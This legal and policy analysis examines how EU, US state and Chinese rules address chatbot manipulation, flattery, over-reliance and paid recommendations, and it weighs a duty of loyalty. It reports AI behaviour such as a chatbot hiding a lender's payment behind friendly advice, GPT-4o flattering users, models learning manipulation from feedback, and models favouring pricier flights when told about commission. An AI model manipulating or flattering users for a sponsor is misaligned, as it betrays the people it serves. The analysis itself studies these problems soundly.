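Unlike Article 14, the bans in Article 5 cover AI systems of every kind, including general chatbots. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban on manipulation into four conditions, all of which must hold:

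1. A company puts an AI system on the market or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

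The guidelines are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, but they are the most detailed official account of how the ban should work.

The chatbot in the loan example clearly meets the first condition and may well meet the second, because it presents a paid recommendation as a friend's advice. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that exploits users' emotional dependency in advertisements to push them into significantly harmful financial decisions. Warmth alone would not be enough, and a labelled advertisement below an impartial answer would probably count as lawful persuasion.

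The third condition is harder to meet, because every successful advertisement changes some people's decisions. The chatbots in the book experiment changed many people's choices, but this does not show that those people could no longer make an informed one. The Commission considers that an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and how the AI system may affect one's behaviour. The borrower lacked much of this knowledge, because she did not know about the payment or the credit union. If the chatbot had disclosed the payment, the case against its provider would be weaker, even though labels did little to protect people in the experiments.

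The fourth condition may be the biggest obstacle. The woman lost €90 compared with the cheaper loan, which a regulator might not consider significant. If she kept extending the loan for a year, she would pay €1,200 in fees and still owe the original €500. That loss would be much easier to call significant, especially for someone who cannot pay her rent. The Commission's guidelines list severity, duration, reversibility and the person's vulnerability among the factors to consider.

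The guidelines also list the number of people affected, but add that the effect on each individual must be significant. A chatbot that cost a million borrowers €90 each, or €90 million in total, might therefore not break this ban. This is a serious weakness because chatbots can do a little harm to each of a great many people.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It does not require a manipulative or deceptive technique, so it may fit the loan example better if the company used the woman's messages about her rent to pick her out. It still requires material distortion of her behaviour and significant harm. She would also have to show that her vulnerability came from a specific social or economic situation. The Act's introduction gives extreme poverty as an example, and one missed rent payment may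 fall short of that.

Neither ban requires the company to have intended the harm. The Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques because they exploit weaknesses in training on human feedback. Users' ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter people in a similar way. However, the ban does not cover a system whose manipulation is incidental if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm.

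The Commission also distinguishes deception from the ordinary mistakes of language models. A model that incidentally invents facts may not be using a deceptive technique, particularly if its provider has told users about its limits, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health. The ban therefore does little about advice that is wrong but not deceptive, which caused over-reliance in many of the experiments.

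A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. About a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced that it was enforcing them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Digital Omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office solely responsible, with some exceptions, for supervising systems that run on their provider's own model. The AI Office would therefore normally supervise the maker of a general chatbot, while national authorities would supervise a shop or bank that built an assistant on another company's model.

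### Telling people that they are talking to AI

Since August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know from the start that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says this should help people "calibrate their trust". Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

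The notice is useful when someone might mistake a chatbot for a person, for example on a helpline. It would not help the woman who took the loan, because she already knew she was using a chatbot. She did not know about the payment from the lender, and Article 50 does not require the provider to reveal it. Knowing that they are dealing with AI may also make people less wary of a sales message, as in the experiments by Hwang and colleagues.

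### Unfair commercial practices

Ordinary consumer law is probably the best way to challenge the sponsored loan. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, such as signing a contract. An authority does not have to prove that anyone changed their mind or that the harm was significant, so a loss of €90 could be enough.

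Under the Directive, a trader misleads consumers by failing to reveal a commercial purpose if the purpose is not clear from the context and hiding it is likely to affect their decisions. The loan example fits this description well. The Directive also bans search results that hide payments for a higher ranking, although it is less clear whether a recommendation in conversation counts as a search result. A borrower may be able to claim compensation or cancel a contract under national laws based on the Directive. Since November 2026, EU rules on consumer credit have also required loan advertisements to warn that borrowing costs money.

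This law defines the average consumer as reasonably well informed and observant. In a 2024 case involving the lender Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice held that this definition does not exclude the possibility that cognitive biases impair a person's decisions. A consumer authority could therefore use evidence about how people react to warm or confident advice from a chatbot, including whether they accept it without checking.

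The rules protect users less when a chatbot discloses its commercial purpose. If the chatbot had clearly said that the lender paid for the recommendation, its provider would have a good defence against the charge of hiding that purpose. An authority would then have to show that the recommendation was unfair in some other way, such as by making misleading statements about the cost or putting pressure on a person in distress.

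### Product liability and the planned Digital Fairness Act

The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. It covers products that companies put on the market after that date. The directive expressly treats software as a product, even when people use it over the internet. In California, the families suing OpenAI are still arguing over whether software is a product, a question the directive largely settles for the EU.

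The Directive covers death, physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A user who developed a diagnosed psychiatric illness because of a defective chatbot could claim, but ordinary distress would not qualify. The Directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help the woman recover her €90.

Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These powers could help families who have a person's chats but not the company's records of how it trained and tested the model.

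It is less clear whether bad advice makes a chatbot defective. The Directive's introduction states that information is not a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice injured her skin, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot's provider could likewise argue that bad advice does not make its product defective. The claimant could answer that software produced the advice, and that a safer design would have asked questions or refused. The claimant's argument seems stronger when the complaint concerns a feature such as memory, or a failure to respond to a crisis, than when it concerns a single wrong fact.

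In 2025 the Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability, so people whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive depend mostly on national law. The Commission plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act against manipulative and addictive design online, which its 2026 work programme scheduled for the last quarter of the year. The Act can impose no duties until Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text, which took them more than three years for the AI Act.

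### Whether human oversight protects anyone

Awareness of automation bias does not reliably prevent it. Skitka's warning to students only partly helped, and training in AI did not stop physicians in Pakistan from following planted errors. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will still treat Article 14 as a duty to give notice, which they could meet with a paragraph in a manual.

A warning about automation bias may shift blame to the person overseeing the system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies give agencies a false sense of security about faulty algorithms. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it. A warning would make this easier, since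 the company could say it had told the employee not to rely on the system.

Green's criticism applies less to the AI Act than to a policy that relies on human oversight alone. The Act also requires high-risk systems to meet standards for accuracy, robustness and risk management, and the oversight required by Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain. But regulators may be more willing to tolerate a system that makes errors if they are confident that an overseer will catch them.

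Article 14 also mentions only over-reliance, not under-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that providers could try to comply by encouraging overseers to reject the system's output more often. This may protect human control, but people also suffer when an overseer rejects good advice, as physicians in several trials seem to have done.

Enforcing a duty about awareness is also difficult. A single wrong decision rarely shows that an overseer relied too much on a system, because they might have made the same mistake without it. Authorities may need experts to examine overseers' training and workload, and records of how long each decision took. For example, an employee who approves complex refusals at a rate of one every four seconds is probably not checking them.

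Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow the example of a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. The overseer could reasonably read this as a sign of discrimination or as a difference of only one person. If she accepts the result, we cannot tell from the outcome alone whether she used her judgement or deferred to the system.

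European data protection law comes closer to regulating reliance itself. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that the agency's score was itself such a decision if a lender relied on it heavily when deciding whether to grant a loan. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could make its staff aware of automation bias, as the AI Act requires, and still be making automated decisions in this sense. But outsiders would again struggle to prove how much the staff relied on the score.

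Defenders of oversight can reply that these are reasons to improve it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider who never checks whether its measures work has not met that standard. They want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research and to allow specific measures against automation bias. Some design changes have helped in experiments, such as having an AI withhold its less certain predictions.

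The Act already sets a stricter procedure for certain remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before a deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Skitka's two-person crews did no better than people working alone, but the members of each crew worked together. Two people who cannot see each other's answers may do better, unless a convincing false match misleads them both.

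Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement might be the best approach, but they doubt that legislators would require something so expensive for every high-risk system. An organisation could plant known errors in its overseers' work, count how many they catch, and compare the result with how people do on the same cases without AI. There is no agreed pass mark, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that effective oversight remains hard to define and that requirements for it are particularly difficult to test.

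If overseers caught 40 out of 50 planted errors, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69 to 91 per cent. Estimating that rate to within five percentage points either way would take about 250 planted errors. But a test with so many errors could make the overseers look better than they are, because people check more carefully when they find mistakes often.

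## American and Chinese rules for chatbots that act as companions or advisers

The EU's ban on manipulation applies only when the harm is significant. Several American states and China have begun to regulate specific chatbot behaviors, such as posing as human or flattering a child, often without requiring proof of harm. Most of these rules are meant to stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a person or becoming dependent on it. Fewer rules cover chatbots that pose as professionals, and hardly any cover a company's financial interest in the advice.

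State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills specifically about chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). By September, 12 states had passed laws on companion chatbots, partly in response to the deaths that led to the lawsuits against OpenAI and Character Technologies. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026), and the others take effect in 2027.

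### Reminders and crisis protocols

New York's first law on companions, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), requires companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human. California followed with SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025. China's measures on "human-like interactive services" took effect in July 2026. The three sets of rules compare as follows:

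| | New York (2025 law) | California (SB 243) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 |
| Notice that the user is talking to AI | All users | Anyone who might reasonably be misled, and all known minors | All users |
| Repeated reminders | All users, every three hours | Known minors, every three hours | All users, every two hours, about time spent |
| If a user mentions suicide | Refer them to a crisis service | Refer them to a crisis service | Step in, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if life is clearly at risk |
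| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Private lawsuits, at least $1,000 per violation | Regulators, up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) or suspension of the service |

The American laws differ in which chatbots they cover. New York defines a companion as a system that remembers its users, asks them unprompted questions about their emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to qualify, and the law exempts those designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any chatbot capable of meeting a user's social needs, and exempts productivity tools only if people use them for nothing else. A general assistant that helps someone with both spreadsheets and a divorce therefore fits California's definition much better than New York's.

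Companies have a commercial interest in such definitions. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

Both states require companies to have a protocol for users who talk about suicide, which must include referring them to a crisis service. From July 2027, companies in California must also report how many of these referrals they made each year. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. A report of this kind would count those referrals without showing whether the rest of the conversation helped him or made things worse.

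California lets anyone injured by a violation sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. New York's law has no such right, as Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* notes, so users there depend on the attorney general to enforce the law. Even in California, a private lawsuit may be hard to win, because a teenager who never got a reminder would have to show that its absence caused the injury, which is difficult if reminders don't work.

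### China's duty to detect dependence

China requires more of companies, which must watch for signs of excessive dependence or addiction and give users who show them a pop-up or similar notice. Companies must also let people leave a conversation easily and may not prolong it to keep them there. Some English summaries, including Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), apply the two-hour reminder only to users who seem dependent. According to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), the reminder applies to all users, and the notice about dependence is a separate duty.

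The measures also ban companies from pandering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, and from manipulating them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Both bans apply to users of all ages, and companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives at all. Services that answer questions or help with work are exempt unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

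ByteDance and Alibaba discontinued the companion features of their main chatbots on the day the measures took effect, and Tencent had removed its own two weeks earlier, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). The rules changed what companies offered, but it is unclear whether fewer people became dependent. ByteDance let users move their data to a sister app, and several other chatbots reportedly had an influx of users.

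To detect dependence, a company has to analyse intimate conversations, and its system will make mistakes. Suppose a service has a million users and 0.15 per cent of them, the share OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. A system that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. Calling a user's mother by mistake could do a lot of harm, unlike showing an unneeded pop-up, which does little. The measures require that call only when the danger is clear, and a company could have a person check each case first.

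Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) argue that the measures define vulnerability too narrowly and propose taking users' mental condition into account. The special protections cover only minors and elderly people, so a depressed 40-year-old gets just the general protections, although he may be at greater risk than a healthy 70-year-old.

Another Chinese scholar, Xin Yanyan (2026), compared a draft of the measures with the first New York and California laws. She concluded that the American approach lets people decide what relationship they want with a chatbot and intervenes mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while China's also tries to protect users' social relationships. Her description is still fair for adults, but it no longer fits American rules for children.

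### Whether reminders reduce reliance

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, argued in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know they are talking to AI but start to treat it like a human anyway, and that a reminder that the chatbot is AI interrupts this. A reminder could also correct someone who thinks a chatbot is human.

Experiments on how people treat advice from AI offer little support for the first mechanism. In the studies by Zhang and by Cheng and colleagues, labelling advice as AI did not noticeably weaken its influence. In the studies by Hwang and colleagues, the label made a sales message more credible. The heavy users whom Manoli and colleagues studied already denied that their chatbots had real human qualities, so they would have learned nothing new from a notice.

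These experiments do not refute Bores, because none of them interrupted a long conversation. Online gambling offers a closer comparison. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) studied 1.6 million sessions on a site that showed players a message after 1,000 consecutive games. Of the players who saw a plain message, 0.67 per cent stopped. This rose to 1.39 per cent with a message that also compared their play with other people's and invited them to reflect on it. The wording made a difference, but more than 98 per cent of the players who saw the better message kept playing.

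Talking to a chatbot differs from gambling, and a reminder that the chatbot is not human might make users more sceptical of its next piece of advice even if they keep talking. But it might also make them trust the chatbot more, because many of the people interviewed by Volpato and colleagues confided in chatbots because they had fewer social worries with a machine than with other people. Being told "you are not talking to a human" could reassure them.

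The timing of the reminders is another weakness. Someone who has nine 20-minute conversations in a day spends three hours with a chatbot, but may never have a continuous session long enough to trigger New York's or California's repeated reminder. A regulator could test the reminders cheaply by having companies randomly vary the timing and wording, then comparing how long people use the chatbot and how often they follow bad advice.

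### Limits on flattery and memory for children

New York and California have since moved from requiring reminders to regulating how chatbots behave. On 28 October 2026, New York's governor signed a law that bans a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18 from 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Under the law (New York State Senate, 2026, *S. 9051--B*), a chatbot may not flatter a minor, suggest that it has human emotions, imply a personal relationship or present its output as its own opinion. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation without having to prove that anyone was harmed.

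The law covers almost any generative chatbot that holds a continuing conversation, except tools that cannot discuss anything outside a narrow business purpose. Companies must check users' ages before giving them the features banned for children. Brinsa (2026) points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that adults will get the child's version until they prove their age.

Flattery is a sensible target, given how much it affected people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, but the law does not define it. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that". This could count as illegal flattery, even though it could also encourage a frightened child to keep talking. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, warns that the law could force companies to restrict tutoring and homework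 tools, and says its vagueness raises free speech concerns.

It is also unclear whether a single bad reply breaks the law. No developer can guarantee that a language model will never flatter anyone. If a chatbot sent minors in New York a million messages a day and one in 10,000 was flattering, they would receive 100 flattering messages a day. If each counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million a day. A court might well reject that reading, but the risk gives companies a strong reason to exclude minors altogether.

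The rule on memory could do harm because it bars a chatbot from using personal or health information that a minor shared more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The rule also seems to prevent a chatbot from being more careful with a boy because he talked about suicide the night before.

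California's new law, known as Adam's Law, avoids this problem by exempting information needed to keep a child safe. It also allows some memory for users aged 16 and over, if the company has controls that stop that memory from weakening the safety measures. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to take "reasonable measures" against excessive flattery, claims of a special understanding of the child and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, so a company that tries hard and sometimes fails has a much better defence than it would in New York.

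By default, SB 1119 also limits children to an hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. They do not depend on a child paying attention to a message, but they could still fail if the child moves to another company's chatbot or gets past the age check. They may also cut off a child who has nobody else to talk to.

For the first half of 2027, companies in California will apparently have no duty under either SB 243 or SB 1119 to remind children to take a break. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special rules for minors, including the break reminder every three hours, but sets no date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, whereas SB 1119's replacement duties start on 1 July 2027. Independent audits start later, by January 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from them until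 2032.

### Chatbots that pose as professionals

California already barred unlicensed people from using titles such as "doctor". AB 489, in force since January 2026, extends this ban to companies whose AI or advertising implies that a licensed human professional is giving the care or advice. The boards that license those professions enforce it. Colorado's companion law, which takes effect in 2027, also covers claims to be a dietitian or a lawyer.

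These laws can stop a chatbot from claiming to be a psychiatrist, but such claims are probably a minor cause of over-reliance. In the experiment by Shekar and colleagues, readers accepted most of the AI's low-accuracy medical answers even though they didn't know who had written them.

Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. The state can fine violators up to $10,000. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight states with laws specifically about mental health chatbots, including Illinois, Nevada and Utah.

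Illinois's ban can be defended on the grounds that patients cannot judge the quality of therapy and a licence gives some assurance of it, but the ban applies whether or not a particular chatbot works. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot with 210 adults. After four weeks, the symptoms of those who used it had improved more than those of people on a waiting list. Researchers monitored the conversations, so the trial does not show that unsupervised chatbots are safe, and it did not compare Therabot with a human therapist. The results do suggest that some people in Illinois will lose useful help, especially those who cannot afford a licensed therapist.

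The ban may also miss the most common case, in which someone tells a general assistant about a panic attack. The conversation may be much the same as with a therapy app, but the assistant's maker can reply that it never offered therapy. SB 1119 deals with both problems for children. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, whatever they call the service, but exempts products that federal regulators oversee as medical devices.

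### Advertising and conflicts of interest

Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, is one of the few laws to address an adviser's commercial motive. A mental health chatbot that advertises a product in a conversation must clearly identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship or business relationship. The company may not use what people tell the chatbot to decide whether to show them an advertisement, which one to show or how to present it. With limited exceptions, it also may not sell their messages.

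The disclosure rule probably protects users less than the targeting rule. Labels had little effect in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. A company that cannot use a confession about debt to choose an advertisement loses its best opportunity to exploit someone, whether or not the person reads the label. But the law covers only chatbots that claim to help with mental health or that a reasonable person would expect to do so. It would probably not protect the woman in the earlier example, who told a general chatbot about her rent and got a paid recommendation for an expensive loan.

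SB 1119 has a similar rule for children that covers more chatbots. From July 2027, companies may not use personal information from a child's chat to target advertising, although they may show labelled advertisements related to an interest the child expresses in that session. They must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from asking for purchases as a condition of continuing the relationship. The restriction on advertising within the conversation does not apply to recommendations that the user explicitly asks for. This exception could matter a good deal because people are most likely to take a recommendation they requested.

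In July 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, proposed stricter rules for investment firms. Firms would have had to examine whether the technology they used with investors put the firm's interests first. If it did, they would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, rather than just disclose it.

This fits the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, in which disclosure did not protect people. Brokers must already act in a customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. The proposal also covered an app's design and prompts, which may influence people without recommending anything.

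Critics objected that the SEC's proposal defined the technology so broadly that an ordinary spreadsheet could count. This was a serious flaw, because firms would have had to review harmless tools along with persuasive ones. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. A narrower version, limited to systems that talk to customers or adapt to their behaviour, would have met much of this criticism. Neither version would have covered a general chatbot whose maker is not a broker or an investment adviser.

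### Federal action

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement. The FTC can demand such information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The question about making money from engagement is especially useful, since outsiders can rarely tell whether a company keeps a feature because it helps people or because it keeps them talking.

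In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The investigation reportedly covers safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, so over-reliance may be only a small part of it. State attorneys general have also used existing laws on consumer protection, licensing and advertising (PYMNTS, *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws*, 2026). Unlike most of the new companion laws, these laws apply to adults and to every kind of chatbot.

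The federal government has also tried to limit state rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a budget bill provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to identify laws that might cost states some federal funding. An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law. This one directed officials to leave child safety laws out of their proposal for overriding state rules, so New York's and California's protections for minors are safer than rules that protect adults.

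### A duty of loyalty

All these laws forbid particular practices, so a company can look for others that legislators did not think of. A more general proposal would give companies a duty of loyalty to their users, like the one doctors and lawyers have to their patients and clients.

The legal scholar Jack Balkin made the best-known argument for this in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A fiduciary, such as a lawyer, is someone whom the law requires to act in another person's interests. Clients need a lawyer's skill, cannot easily check the work, and reveal secrets the lawyer could use against them. Balkin argued that people depend on online companies in a similar way. The companies know a great deal about their users, who know little about how the companies operate, and they encourage users to trust them. He concluded that the law should stop the companies from using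 what they learn to betray that trust, though their duties could be narrower than a doctor's.

The argument fits chatbots better than social networks, because people ask chatbots for advice and confide in them. It also matters for whether laws like New York's can survive a free speech challenge. Balkin pointed out that the First Amendment does not let a lawyer exploit a client's secrets just because the lawyer does so by speaking. If a chatbot's maker has a similar relationship with its users, the state may have more room to regulate what the chatbot tells them. That room is limited, however, because the Supreme Court declined in 2018 to treat professional speech as a separate, less protected category.

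In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan, who later led the FTC, and David Pozen objected that directors must ultimately serve stockholders under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. If a company earns its money by holding people's attention and selling advertising, what is good for users will often be bad for stockholders, and its directors cannot be loyal to both. Khan and Pozen also feared that the proposal would make such businesses look more trustworthy than they are, and divert effort from reforms that would change how they make money or reduce their market power.

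Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors' duties to stockholders do not permit them to break the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors would have to comply even if that reduced profits, just as they must obey pollution laws. This answers the legal objection but does much less to answer the practical one. A company under pressure to raise revenue will be tempted to be as disloyal as it can get away with, and a slightly biased recommendation is harder to detect than pollution.

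The corporate form of some AI companies weakens the objection a little further. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is the company through which OpenAI runs its business. Delaware law requires directors of such corporations to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects, so they can put users first in some decisions. But users cannot sue to enforce this duty, because the law reserves that right for stockholders with a large enough stake.

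Later writers have tried to define loyalty more precisely. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed barring companies from handling data or designing technology in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Aguirre and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *AI Loyalty* (2020), arguing that developers should consider from the start whose interests a system serves and tell users about any conflict. Benthall and Shekman's *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes how developers can identify the people a system serves, work out what is in their interests, and design and audit the system accordingly.

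A duty of loyalty would help the woman with the expensive loan. A loyal adviser could not take money to recommend a loan with a €100 fee when a credit union charged €10. She would not have to prove that the chatbot manipulated her, that the extra €90 was a significant loss, or that she was vulnerable. Disclosing the payment would not necessarily be a defence, just as telling the patient does not excuse a doctor who takes money to prescribe the wrong drug.

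A duty of loyalty is harder to apply to flattery. A loyal adviser should tell people unwelcome truths, but someone who only wants encouragement before a job interview may reasonably object to a list of their faults. The duty also protects only the user. If a woman asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, the company could argue that loyalty requires the chatbot to take her side, as it would require her lawyer to. Loyalty doesn't cover honest mistakes, such as getting a drug dose wrong, so users would also need a duty of care, which requires reasonable competence.

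The duty would be easiest to enforce where money is involved. A regulator could demand the instructions that a bank or travel site gives its chatbot, run the same questions with and without them, and see whether the recommendations change. In the flight tests by Wu and colleagues, a few sentences about commission made most models favour the more expensive ticket. A regulator who found such sentences would have good evidence of disloyalty without having to prove what any customer believed about the chatbot.
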